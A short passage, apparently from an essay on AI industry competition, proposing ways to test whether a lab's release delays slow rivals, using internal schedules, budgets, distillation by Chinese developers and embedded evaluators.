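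Labs' internal schedules would be much more informative. If labs bring forward training runs and launches after a competitor's release but don't change them when a competitor waits, then waiting gains more time than the simple rule predicts. If the schedules stay the same in both cases, that would support Karnofsky. Comparing schedules requires the dates when training ended as well as release dates, because a lab can be months ahead in private. Similarly, budget decisions from the weeks before and after ChatGPT's launch could show how much investment the launch caused.

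If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, they should fall further behind American models when American labs withhold new models or block the copying of their outputs. The effect should be greatest for the developers that distil most. Recent chip restrictions will make this harder to test, because they could also slow these companies.

Embedded evaluators could collect some of this information at Anthropic now, including how the company's plans change when a rival releases a model. They would need similar access at OpenAI and Google to find out whether Anthropic's delay changes anything there.
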